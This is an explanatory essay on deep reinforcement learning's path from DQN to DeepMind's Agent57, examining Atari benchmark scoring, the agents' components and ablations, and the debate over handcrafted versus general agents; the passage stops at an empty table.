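# Is deep reinforcement learning moving toward handcrafted modular agents or general-purpose ones?

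## What the dispute is about, and how Atari scores are read

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. Researchers have long compared their programs, called agents, on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. In March 2020 the AI company DeepMind announced an agent called Agent57. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented it as the first deep RL agent to score above a human baseline on all 57 games of the standard set.

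Agent57 is an older, simpler agent with added parts, including a memory that helps it detect unfamiliar places and a controller that adjusts how much it explores. Some observers saw researchers adding another handmade part each time a game proved too hard, which would mean the field is moving toward handcrafted agents. Others saw a single learning system that could handle more kinds of task than any before it. Both readings are possible because "general" and "handcrafted" each have several meanings, and because an Atari score can leave out as much about an agent as it shows.

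### How an agent learns: the case of DQN

Agent57 descends from DQN (Deep Q-Network), which is simple enough to serve as the running example. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, connected a neural network to an emulator, a program that imitates the console. At each step, the agent receives the screen image and picks a joystick action, and the emulator returns a new image and a reward, which is the change in the game score. Nobody gives the agent the game's rules. Its *policy* is how it chooses actions based on what it sees, and learning means finding a policy that collects more reward.

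Rewards can arrive long after the actions that earned them, so the agent aims at a discounted sum of future rewards:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight and a reward 1,000 steps away keeps almost none. At 0.9999, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 90%. Some games need that long horizon, but Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues point out that others become slow and unstable to learn when distant rewards weigh too much.

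DQN learns a *value function*, written $Q(s,a)$: the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and plays as well as possible afterwards. The best possible values obey an identity known as the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

where $s'$ is the situation that follows. In words, the value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best action available next. DQN turns this into a training exercise. The network predicts a value for every action, the agent acts, and the program compares the prediction with the reward received plus the discounted best prediction for the next screen. It then nudges the network's weights to shrink the gap. A policy comes for free: pick the action with the highest predicted value.

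An agent that always did so would never find out whether something else works better, so it also needs *exploration*. DQN's method, epsilon-greedy, takes a random action with probability epsilon. Mnih and colleagues lowered epsilon from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of play and held it there for the remaining nine million. This method is crude because random button presses almost never score in a game that demands hundreds of correct actions before the first point.

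DQN also has a *replay buffer*, a store of recent experience from which the program draws random samples for training. Consecutive frames are nearly alike, and learning from them in order can cause feedback loops. Random sampling breaks up the sequence and lets the network learn from each experience many times. The enlarged DQN of 2015 kept the buffer and, for stability, took its training targets from a second copy of the network that changed less often. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that switching off replay severely reduced performance. So even DQN, which people treat as the simple ancestor of later agents, depended on a part that its designers chose to add.

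DQN is *model-free*, meaning it estimates values directly from experience and never predicts the next screen. A *model-based* agent also uses a model of what its actions lead to, and can try out moves in that model before choosing one. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) gave two search programs the emulator as a perfect model. On 49 of 55 games, at least one of them beat the learning agents of the day and some trivial baselines. The programs took around 15 seconds to choose each action, and they could not search exhaustively because looking just one second ahead that way would take roughly $10^{75}$ simulated steps.

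### What "general" can mean

Mnih and colleagues used one network design and one learning algorithm on seven games, with nearly identical settings. DQN is therefore a *general algorithm*, meaning one learning procedure with one set of settings, trained afresh on each task. *Agent57* by Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), the paper behind the DeepMind announcement, uses "general" in this sense when it notes that no earlier algorithm had passed the human baseline on all 57 games with a single set of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate).

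A *general network* is more demanding because one set of trained weights must perform many tasks. Agent57 doesn't qualify, since it can learn 57 games but not all at once, and has to retrain for each. MIT Technology Review remarked at the time that people often miss this.

Generality can also mean success on tasks that the agent, or its designers, had not met before. Bellemare and colleagues wanted researchers to tune their methods on five games and then run them on 50 others, ideally only once. That protocol tests whether the designers' choices work on new games, though the agent still trains on every game. One of their own methods, which detected objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five tuning games but much worse on the rest.

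A harsher version allows no further training. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, took agents that had already learned a game and changed the game slightly, mostly to make it easier. In Pong, the computer opponent follows the ball, so an agent can do well by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The researchers froze the opponent whenever the ball was travelling toward the agent, which should help a player who understands Pong. Across about 30 such changes to 17 games, every kind of agent they tested lost a significant share of its score, while human players could keep up their scores on many of the changed games. The agent that lost the least, about 20%, works from a description of the objects on screen instead of raw pixels. This result counts against treating built-in structure as the opposite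 of generality, although Blüml and colleagues note that such agents need adapting to each domain.

An agent can do very well by one of these standards and fail another. The Pong agents came out of perfectly good general algorithms.

### What "handcrafted" can mean, and why "modular" is different

Handcrafted means put in by a human designer instead of learned from data, and designers put in quite different things.

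The least general is *knowledge of a particular game* or family of games. Before DQN, researchers wrote object detectors for single titles such as Pitfall!. For years afterwards, many agents still received subtler help, such as a list of only the joystick actions that have an effect in the current game, or a signal each time they lost a life. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) retested Rainbow, an agent that combines six improvements to DQN, without either kind of help and with some randomness added to the controls. On a scale where 100% is the human world record, its median score fell from 4.20% to 2.61%. That drop is nearly as large as the gap they found between DQN and Rainbow. They changed all three conditions together, so the drop can't be attributed to game knowledge alone, but it shows how much apparent progress can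 depend on the test conditions.

A *built-in mechanism meant for any task*, such as the replay buffer or epsilon-greedy exploration, contains no information about a given game. It still reflects a human guess about what tasks are like, and the guess can be wrong. DQN, for instance, sets every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 so that one learning rate suits games with very different scoring. In Bowling, ten strikes in a row lead to a single reward of 300, which the agent registers as 1, so it learns to knock the pins down one at a time.

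*Tuning of hyperparameters by people* is the hardest to see from outside. DQN normally acts on every fourth frame, but the enemy lasers in Space Invaders blink at a rate that made them invisible at that interval, so Mnih and colleagues used every third frame for that game alone, a tiny exception that they disclosed. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues found that some researchers had gone further, either choosing settings based on results from the entire set of games or optimising them for each game. An algorithm tuned in these ways may do well on the 57 games without being much use on others.

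Machado and colleagues also write that neural networks replaced the need for good handcrafted features with the need for an effective architecture and algorithm. Much of the designers' work moved from describing the screen to designing the learner, so DQN's leap toward learning looks smaller when we count human design decisions rather than handmade features.

Whether an agent is *modular*, meaning made of distinct parts with separate jobs, is a separate question, because each part can be fixed or learned. DQN's exploration schedule is a few numbers chosen by a person. A program that raised and lowered epsilon according to the agent's scores would do the same job but learn from data. An agent with a single undivided network can also depend heavily on its designers, who pick the layers, crop the image and rescale the rewards. Usually a person writes the mechanism and the agent learns its contents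 from experience. The number of parts in an agent is therefore a poor measure of how much of its behaviour people specified by hand.

### The Atari benchmark and its scale

Bellemare and colleagues built the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software that turns Atari games into reinforcement learning problems. They wanted tasks that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to resemble practical problems, and made by an independent party, so that no experimenter could shape the tests to suit a favoured method. Commercial Atari games, written for a machine with 18 joystick actions and 128 bytes of memory, met all three requirements. Their study covered 55 games, and later researchers settled on a standard set of 57.

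Raw scores mean different things in different games, so researchers convert them to a *human-normalised score*:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Random play comes out at 0% and the human baseline at 100%. Here is what the formula gives for the average scores that Mnih and colleagues printed in 2013, where the human is an expert player after about two hours on each game:

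| Game | Random | DQN | Human | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

The mean of the last column is 143%, mostly because of Breakout, even though DQN loses to the human on four of the seven games and scores close to zero on three of those. The median, 53%, better describes the middle of the table, but it would be the same if DQN scored zero on the bottom three games.

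Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues make the same point with two imaginary agents and 20 tasks. Agent A scores 500% on eight tasks, 200% on four and 0% on the remaining eight. Agent B scores 150% on every task.

| | Mean | Median | 5th percentile | Tasks at or above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 240% | 200% | 0% | 12 of 20 |
| Agent B | 150% | 150% | 150% | 20 of 20 |

A is ahead on both averages, even though it has learned nothing on eight tasks. B ranks higher on the 5th-percentile score, which reflects the bottom 5% of the results, because A scores zero there and B scores 150%, as it does everywhere else. The median shows how well an agent plays a typical game, while the lowest scores show how widely it can play.

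Real agents have combined a high median score with very low scores on some games. MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model, has a median of 2,041% in the tables of *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022), but its 5th-percentile score is 0.03%, according to Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues. *Atari-5* helps explain this gap. Scores on many Atari games are so strongly correlated that five games predict the 57-game median to within about 10%. Games that require hard exploration predict it poorly, since many algorithms score no better than random on them. The median could therefore rise for years without any progress on those games.

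*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) instead recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. It resists outliers and needs fewer training runs than the median to detect an improvement. But it discards most of the evidence about breadth. Agents A and B would score 230% and 150%, so A would again rank higher. The 5th percentile has a different weakness. With 57 games, it depends on roughly the third- or fourth-worst result, so a designer can change it greatly by improving an agent's scores on a few of its worst games.

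### How good is the human?

All of these percentages depend on whose score counts as 100%. Google Research attributes the baseline published with the 2015 DQN to a professional games tester, while Toromanoff and colleagues call it a beginner's. Either way, the baseline scores are low by the standards of serious players. Toromanoff and colleagues collected world records for 58 games and put them on the usual scale. The median record was about 4,400% and the mean about 99,300%, compared with roughly 200% and 800% for Rainbow. When they counted the records as 100% instead, their own improved agent had a median of 3.1%.

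The records are a hard standard to meet, since players set them over many hours and researchers usually stop an agent's game after 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues removed that limit for the 3.1% figure, but the gap hardly closed. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) adds that a superhuman agent should learn as fast as a person. Agents are commonly trained on 200 million frames of a game, which is about 39 days of continuous play, and Aitchison and colleagues estimate that the number of frames used to achieve the best results grew more than a thousandfold between the 2015 DQN and Agent57.

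This is a strong objection to the word "superhuman", but a weaker one to comparisons of breadth, because every agent is measured against the same baseline and a score near zero is a failure by any standard. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues concede that the baseline may underestimate what people can do, and they treat 100% as a mark of "reasonable performance", which is about the strongest claim the baseline supports.

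## How Agent57 works and what it scored

By 2019, the best agents passed the human baseline on a little over 50 of the 57 games and kept failing on the same few. Puigdomènech and colleagues name four games that had defeated deep RL agents since the benchmark appeared: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Skiing and Solaris. (The list is a little too neat, because an exploration method from 2018 had already beaten the human on Montezuma's Revenge, though it scored nothing on Pitfall!.)

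Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall! are hard because the first points are far from the start. Skiing and Solaris are hard because of *credit assignment*, which means working out which earlier action led to a reward. In Skiing, the agent steers a skier downhill through a series of gates and gets its only reward at the end. The reward depends on the time taken, with five seconds added for each missed gate, so an agent that misses the first gate gets no sign of the mistake until the run is over.

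Agent57 descends from DQN through two intermediate agents, R2D2 and Never Give Up.

### R2D2: short-term memory and many players at once

DQN chooses each action from the last few frames, so it can't use information from earlier frames. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues) introduced R2D2 (Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN), which adds short-term memory using an LSTM. An LSTM is a kind of recurrent network that passes a set of numbers from each step to the next and learns what to keep in them. With this memory, an agent counting the chairs in a building (an example from Puigdomènech and colleagues) could keep a running total as it moves from room to room.

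R2D2 also gathers experience much faster. DQN plays one copy of a game, while R2D2 has 256 *actors*, each playing its own copy and sending what happens to a shared replay buffer. A separate *learner* trains the network on samples from the buffer and regularly sends new weights to the actors. The buffer is *prioritised*, so the learner more often replays experience that the network predicted badly. Agent57 uses the same arrangement, and its actors take random actions at different rates, from about 0.03% of the time to 40%.

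Memory and replay are hard to combine. A stored stretch of play begins with memory contents that an older version of the network produced, and these may no longer fit the newer weights when the learner replays it. Kapturowski and colleagues studied this problem and found a better training strategy by experiment.

A smaller change in R2D2 addresses the Bowling problem from the previous section, in which DQN treats a reward of 300 as 1. R2D2 compresses large values with a function close to a square root, so 300 becomes about 16.6 and 1 becomes about 0.4. Large rewards still count for more, but they don't dominate training.

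Kapturowski and colleagues used one network design and one set of hyperparameters, and R2D2 beat the human on 52 games. It did not beat the human on the four games above or on Private Eye, another exploration game. Puigdomènech and colleagues reported that R2D2 scored 0 on Pitfall! and did slightly worse than random play on Skiing.

### Never Give Up: a reward for unfamiliar places

R2D2 still explores by pressing random buttons. The usual remedy is to add an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent gives itself for reaching unfamiliar states, to the *extrinsic reward* from the game. In most earlier designs, the intrinsic reward for a place faded as the agent got used to it. Once that reward was gone, the agent had no incentive to return, even if the place led somewhere new. On Montezuma's Revenge, designers had to set the rate of fading carefully so that the agent could reliably leave the first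 room by the time the intrinsic reward there ran out.

*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced NGU, an agent built on R2D2. NGU's intrinsic reward multiplies a bonus that resets each episode (one full play of the game) by a factor that fades over the course of training.

The first bonus comes from an *episodic memory*, a list that starts each episode empty. At each step, the agent adds a compact description of the current screen and compares it with the ten most similar entries already there. Each comparison gives a similarity between 0 and 1. The sum of these similarities, $n$, is a rough count of how often the agent has seen similar screens in the episode. The bonus is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it falls from 1 when $n$ is 1 to 0.5 when $n$ is 4.

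Whether a screen counts as new depends on how NGU judges similarity. If every visual change counted, an agent on a busy street could stand still and see something new every second. NGU therefore learns its descriptions of screens by training a network to predict which action the agent took between two consecutive screens. Details that the agent can't influence don't help with this prediction, so the training does little to make the network record them.

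Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested this in a maze whose wall segments changed colour at random on every step, and they rewarded the agent only for novelty. NGU learned to follow each corridor as far as it could before turning back. When an untrained network supplied the descriptions, the agent learned only to avoid the walls, because stepping back and forth between two squares kept producing new colours.

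The slower factor, $\alpha$, uses a method called Random Network Distillation (RND). The designers create a network with random weights and never train it. A second network learns to predict the first one's output on every screen the agent sees. It predicts well on familiar screens and badly on new ones, so its error measures how new a screen is to the agent over its whole lifetime. An average error gives an $\alpha$ of 1, and each standard deviation above the average adds 1. The full intrinsic reward is

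$$r_i = r_{\text{episodic}} \times \min(\max(\alpha, 1),\, 5)$$

Suppose the agent enters a room with an episodic bonus of 0.5. If the prediction error is two standard deviations above average, $\alpha$ is 3 and the reward is 1.5. If the error is six standard deviations above average, $\alpha$ is 7, but the formula caps it at 5, so the reward is 2.5. If the room is very familiar and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the formula raises it to 1, so the reward is 0.5. Lifetime familiarity can remove the extra multiplier but not the episodic bonus, which is why the agent keeps exploring.

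An agent whose exploration bonus never disappears would keep exploring when it should be scoring, so NGU learns a family of 32 policies. Policy $j$ maximises the game reward plus $\beta_j r_i$, where the weight $\beta_j$ ranges from 0, which leaves only the game reward, to 0.3. A single network learns all 32 policies and takes the policy's number as an input, so what it learns while exploring can help the policy with $\beta_j = 0$ score.

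NGU did far better with a large family of policies. With a single exploring policy, it lost at Pong by about 9 points on average, but with 32 policies it won by almost 20. With only two policies it scored nothing on Pitfall!, where the full family averaged 8,400. That was the first positive score on Pitfall! by an agent without human demonstrations, handcrafted features or other privileged information, and the agent had to cross 14 rooms before reaching its first reward. Removing RND cut the score on Montezuma's Revenge from 10,400 to 3,000 but made little difference on Pitfall!.

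NGU beat the human on 51 games, one fewer than R2D2. It beat the human on exploration games where R2D2 had not, but lost on other games, such as Surround, which R2D2 played perfectly and NGU played about as well as a random policy. NGU's median score was also lower, at roughly 1,350% compared with R2D2's 1,920%.

### Agent57: two value networks and a controller

Puigdomènech and colleagues traced the failure on Surround to the shared value network. Game rewards and novelty rewards can differ greatly in size and frequency, and one network had to predict their sum for all 32 policies. Agent57 uses two networks of the same design, one for each kind of reward, and adds their outputs:

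$$Q(s,a,j) = Q_e(s,a,j) + \beta_j\, Q_i(s,a,j)$$

Here $Q_e$ is the expected total game reward and $Q_i$ is the expected total intrinsic reward. These totals can be added as long as both networks evaluate the same policy, so in principle the agent is still solving the same problem as before. Using separate networks lets each one adapt to the scale of its own reward.

The researchers tested the change in a small world, an empty room with one coin. Taking the coin earns 1 point and ends the episode. Suppose the agent is beside the coin. Taking it has $Q_e = 1$ and $Q_i = 0$, while walking on has $Q_e = 0.9$ (the coin will still be there later) and $Q_i = 5$. If these values are the same for every policy, the policy with $\beta = 0$ compares 1 with 0.9 and takes the coin, while the policy with $\beta = 0.3$ compares 1 with $0.9 + 0.3 \times 5 = 2.4$ and walks on. NGU's single network represented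 such opposite behaviours poorly, and its coin-collecting policy got worse as the researchers increased the weight on novelty. With two networks, that policy was far less sensitive to the weight. In Surround, trapping the opponent likewise earns a point but sends the player back to the start, and the agent with two networks played it almost perfectly.

Another weakness of NGU was that it gave each of its 32 policies an equal share of playing time, whether or not the policy was any use in the game at hand. Agent57 adds a *meta-controller* that decides which policies to run. It also gives the policies a much wider range of horizons. Each policy is a pair, $(\beta_j, \gamma_j)$, of a novelty weight and a discount factor. The weights that a discount factor gives to present and future rewards add up to

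$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

so we can read $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the number of steps the agent looks ahead. For 0.99 this is 100 steps, and for 0.9999 it is 10,000. The agent acts on every fourth frame, and the console shows 60 frames a second, so these horizons correspond to about 7 seconds and 11 minutes of play. NGU's longest horizon, at a discount factor of 0.997, was about 22 seconds.

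The 32 pairs cover only some of the possible combinations. The policy that gives novelty no weight has the longest horizon, and the most exploratory one has the shortest, because novelty rewards arrive constantly and don't require a long horizon. The first eight policies give novelty almost no weight and differ mainly in their horizons.

### How the controller chooses

The controller is a *bandit algorithm*, which learns which of several options works best while choosing among them. Each of the 256 actors has its own controller, which picks one of the 32 policies at the start of each episode. The actor follows that policy until the episode ends, and the controller records the game score. The controller ranks each policy by its average score over recent episodes plus a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of those episodes that used the policy.

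Take three policies, a memory of ten episodes and a game with small scores:

| Policy | Times played | Average score | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strong interest in novelty, 100-step horizon | 5 | 3.0 | 0.45 | 3.45 |
| B: some interest, 300-step horizon | 4 | 2.8 | 0.50 | 3.30 |
| C: no interest, 10,000-step horizon | 1 | 2.6 | 1.00 | 3.60 |

C has the lowest average, but the controller picks it because one episode is too little evidence to judge it by. Suppose C now scores 4.0. The oldest episode, a 3.0 by A, drops out of the window. C's average rises to 3.3 over two episodes and its bonus shrinks to 0.71, so its total is 4.01, compared with A's 3.50. If C keeps improving, its episodes will soon fill most of the window. The controller has to drop old episodes because the network changes throughout training, and a policy that was useless a billion frames ago may now be the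 best.

In the real agent, the actors' window holds 160 episodes according to the paper's main text, though its table of settings gives 90. Half of the time, the controller picks at random instead of using the ranking. Those random picks probably matter a great deal, because the bonus can never exceed 1. If the controller uses raw scores, as the published formula implies, a bonus that small is negligible in a game with scores in the thousands.

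A separate controller chooses which policy to use in the test games that produce the reported scores. Its choices varied by game. On Skiing it soon settled on the longest horizon. On Hero it mostly chose policies with strong novelty-seeking and a short horizon. On Gravitar and Beam Rider it started with exploratory policies and moved to long-horizon, score-seeking ones.

The last change only lengthens the stretches of play used to train the recurrent network, from 80 steps in R2D2 and NGU to 160 in Agent57. The network learns what to remember by *backpropagation through time*, in which the learner replays a stretch of play and passes the errors at later steps back to the earlier ones.

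### What the designers supplied

| Part | What the agent learns | What the designers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Values of actions, and what to remember | Network design, learning rate, 160-step window |
| Actors and replay | Which experience it predicts badly | 256 actors, their levels of randomness, the priority rule |
| Episodic memory | How to describe a screen | The bonus formula, ten neighbours, room for 30,000 entries |
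| RND | To predict the random network's output | The random network, the cap of 5 |
| Family of policies | 32 ways of playing | The 32 pairs of novelty weight and discount factor |
| Split value function | Separate values for score and novelty | The rule for adding them |
| Meta-controller | Which pair suits this game at this stage | The ranking rule, the window, the share of random picks |

None of these parts contains a map, an object detector or a rule from any Atari game. By contrast, Go-Explore, another agent with broad success on Atari, relies on shrinking the screen in a way that *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes as highly specific to Atari. Agent57 also works without the two hints that Toromanoff and colleagues removed in their retest. It chooses from all 18 joystick actions and gets no signal when it loses a life. However, it was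 not tested with the added randomness in the controls.

Knowledge of Atari did influence the settings. The NGU researchers chose the size of the screen descriptions, the number of neighbours and the cap of 5 based on results on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, and kept those values for every other game. So the two most celebrated exploration results come from the games the researchers used to tune the exploration method. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues add that the best novelty weight depends on the size of a game's rewards, so 0.3 may not suit other tasks.

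The preference for novelty also relies on tasks rewarding an agent for staying alive and seeking out new things it can control, as commercial games tend to do. Even when trained without the game score, NGU still beat the human on Breakout, Q*bert and Space Invaders. The method would suit a task less well if actions took many steps to show any effect, because NGU learns what it can control by guessing which action was taken between two consecutive screens.

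### The scores

Agent57's 57 wins came from one set of hyperparameters and a new network for each game. These are the summary figures that Puigdomènech and colleagues report, with human-normalised scores in the last three columns:

| Agent | Games above human | Mean | Median | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | 57 | 4,766% | 1,933% | 116.67% |
| R2D2 with controller | 54 | 5,462% | 2,358% | 93.25% |
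| R2D2 | 52 | 4,622% | 1,936% | 50.27% |
| NGU | 51 | 3,422% | 1,360% | 64.10% |
| MuZero | 51 | 5,662% | 2,382% | 0.03% |

MuZero has the highest mean and median. Its median of 2,041% in the previous section comes from different tables, but it would still be higher than Agent57's. MuZero reached 27,469% on Beam Rider but did no better than random play on Venture. Agent57 scored lower on some of the games where MuZero's scores were extremely high, but it did not fail on any game.

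Agent57's 5th percentile score falls between its third- and fourth-worst results, Private Eye at 115% and Pong at 117%. A perfect game of Pong scores only 118%, because the human tester was good at it. Perfect play scores 108% on Skiing and 121% on Surround, so no agent could raise the 5th percentile very far. The jump from 0.03% to 116.67% shows that the failures disappeared, but it is a poor measure of how well Agent57 plays.

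Skiing is the narrowest of Agent57's 57 wins. Agent57 averaged −4,203 against the human's −4,337, a human-normalized score of 101%. The paper gives a spread of 608 points for that average, more than four times the winning margin, and the reported score is the highest that the six-run average reached during training. The claim that Agent57 wins all 57 games is therefore more fragile than it sounds, since a new set of runs could easily beat the human on only 56. Losing Skiing would hardly change the case for Agent57's breadth, though, because earlier agents scored below −14,000 on it.

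This result also took a lot of training. Agent57 beat the human score on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but Skiing took 78 billion, or about 41 years of continuous play. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues later reduced that to 390 million frames with a redesigned agent.

### Which parts made the difference

Puigdomènech and colleagues used ten difficult games for *ablations*, experiments that remove one component to measure its contribution. The table gives average scores for six of the games. The two versions of NGU in the middle of the table each have only one of Agent57's two main additions.

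| Game | Human | NGU | NGU with two value networks | NGU with controller | Agent57, 80-step window | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 19,094 | 11,540 | 7,620 | 7,967 | 9,352 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 15,334 | 15,195 | 2,980 | 16,403 | 18,756 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100,314 | 63,953 | 43,823 | 80,582 | 79,716 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −24,271 | −19,818 | −4,052 | −4,279 | −4,203 |
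| Solaris | 12,327 | 7,254 | 44,771 | 43,964 | 17,254 | 44,200 |
| Surround | 6.5 | −9.3 | 9.8 | −7.6 | 9.6 | 9.5 |

Some of these averages are very noisy, but the large effects are still clear. NGU's Pitfall! score was 8,400 in its own paper and 15,334 in Agent57's. Without the controller and its long horizons, the agent scores worse than a random player on Skiing. With one value network instead of two, it fails at Surround and scores below the human on Pitfall! and Private Eye. Removing the second network lowered Agent57's performance across all ten games by more than 20%, with each score capped at 100%.

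The controller also helped without any novelty reward. Puigdomènech and colleagues gave R2D2 a controller that chose only among discount factors, and the resulting agent beat the human score on 54 games, with a higher mean and median than Agent57. It fell short on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye. Adding episodic memory, RND and novelty-seeking policies therefore brought those three games above the human score but lowered the scores on many of the others.

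Two of the four notorious games required little more than changing one setting in a simpler agent. A version of R2D2 trained with the same loss function as Agent57 scored 6,566 on Solaris. Doubling its backpropagation window, with no other change, raised the score to 52,501, more than four times the human's score and higher than Agent57's. On Skiing, raising the same agent's discount factor to 0.9999 improved its score from −14,576 to −4,596. The paper's text describes this as beating the human, but the score in its table is just short of the human's.

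These results suggest that agents had been failing at Solaris and Skiing partly because nobody had found the right settings. The longer window could be used for every game, since it helped or did no harm overall. However, R2D2 became unstable across the full set of games when it used the higher discount factor, 0.9999, for all of them. A person could have chosen a discount factor for each game, but the result would no longer have been one general algorithm. Agent57's controller chooses the discount factor based on the scores, although it can pick only from 32 pairs that people specified.

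Puigdomènech and colleagues conclude that Agent57 needs all of their additions to consistently reach the human level on the ten games. Their table supports this for the controller and the separate networks, but less convincingly for the longer window, because the 80-step version of Agent57 also has an average score above the human's on all ten.

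## The view that handmade parts are displacing general learning

Soon after DeepMind announced Agent57, an anonymous commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, compared the line of agents from DQN to Agent57 with the expert systems of the 1980s. An expert system did a specialist's job, such as diagnosing infections, by following rules that people had written. When it got a case wrong, its builders usually wrote more rules, which made it better only at that job.

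The commenter found DQN elegant and its successors a "hodge podge of band aids". In the commenter's view, NGU was already an ad hoc mix of patches, and DeepMind had now added a meta-controller, which is a bandit algorithm. The commenter doubted that the win would carry over to other problems and compared it to the *Jeopardy!* quiz show win by Watson, IBM's question-answering program. A reader reposted the comment on LessWrong, another discussion forum, where people were debating the same result.

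The comment is a paragraph of opinion with no experiments behind it, but the argument it points to is a serious one:

1. Each gain on Atari came from a new component.
2. People chose the components after seeing which games their agents failed.
3. Components chosen that way fit the benchmark.
4. So higher scores do not show that learning has become more general.

Agent57 resembles an expert system in how it was developed. In both cases, people looked at the failures and added whatever fixed them. Agent57's parts contain no facts about Atari games, whereas an expert system's rules consist of knowledge about the job, but the argument doesn't require the parts to contain such facts.

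### Did each gain need a new part?

In DeepMind's own history of Agent57, Puigdomènech and colleagues start with DQN and add double DQN, prioritised replay, a "dueling" network design, many actors playing at once, short-term memory, episodic memory, novelty rewards and finally the meta-controller. They write that several changes to DQN were necessary to handle the four notorious games along with the rest.

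A LessWrong user interpreted the same history differently. Every agent has to explore somehow, and DQN's random button presses are about the simplest way to do it. Learning programs are full of simple defaults like this. Replacing one takes a developer's time and often extra computing power, so a more complex method is not always worth using. The user saw Agent57 as DQN after five years of iteration and testing, with some defaults upgraded and others left alone, rather than as a radical new competitor. The user concluded that engineering and data mattered a little more than they had seemed to.

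The argument that these parts replace existing defaults is a good answer to the complaint about elegance, because an agent that explores at random already has an exploration method, just a poor one. It fits the meta-controller, which replaces NGU's equal division of playing time among its policies. It fits less well for the novelty rewards, which don't replace random exploration, since Agent57's actors still press random buttons some of the time.

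The word "each" in the first premise is also too strong. Doubling R2D2's backpropagation window was enough to beat the human on Solaris, and a higher discount factor was nearly enough on Skiing. Puigdomènech and colleagues also found that Agent57's scores kept rising the longer it trained. Another LessWrong reader asked for a comparison that would separate better algorithms from more computing power. Without one, it is hard to know how much of a gain came from a new part.

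### Choosing parts after failures

The evidence that failures guided the designers is much clearer. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) introduced a novelty bonus based on an estimate of how often the agent has seen similar screens. For the main test, the researchers picked five "hard" games out of 60, ones that random button presses explore inefficiently. They took the bonus's success on Montezuma's Revenge as a strong sign that it was useful for exploration.

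Random Network Distillation, which later became part of Agent57, has a similar history. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) began with an agent that was rewarded only for novelty, not score, in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent explored best when this reward continued across games instead of stopping at "game over". The researchers then ran extensive ablations on the same game before comparing their method with others on six hard exploration games.

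Puigdomènech and colleagues also explain what prompted their changes. They write that NGU was not yet the most general agent because its play on Surround was near random and it failed to reach the human baseline on Skiing and Solaris.

A game on which every agent scores zero is a sensible place to find out what agents lack. Puigdomènech and colleagues argue that such games expose problems any general algorithm should be able to handle, namely rewards that arrive late and rewards that are hard to find. They contrast their approach with earlier work that avoided the exploration problem by using handcrafted features, domain knowledge or special pre-training. A critic can accept this and still ask whether a given part solves the general problem or works only on those particular games.

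### How a part comes to fit the benchmark

Suppose researchers try 20 ideas on a game that has defeated every agent. None of the ideas is much good in general, and each has a one-in-ten chance of happening to suit any particular game. The chance that at least one of them works is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

The researchers publish an idea that worked on one game, but it still has only a one-in-ten chance of working on a new one. Its success on the first game was a poor guide to the second, even though nobody cheated and the agent contains no facts about the first game. An idea that solved a problem common to many games would have looked just as good on the first game. To tell the two kinds of idea apart, researchers have to test them, unchanged, on games that weren't used to choose them.

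Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) ran something close to that test in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, the year before Agent57. They noted that the benchmark's original plan was to tune on a few games and test on the others, but researchers had come to commonly tune on Montezuma's Revenge and test only on other games with sparse rewards.

The researchers added several novelty bonuses, one at a time, to the Rainbow agent and trained each version for 200 million frames. The bonuses included the 2016 method, as well as Random Network Distillation and a curiosity module that rewards the agent when it fails to predict the consequences of its own actions. They tuned the bonuses only on Montezuma's Revenge and compared them with plain epsilon-greedy exploration.

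| Games | What happened |
|---|---|
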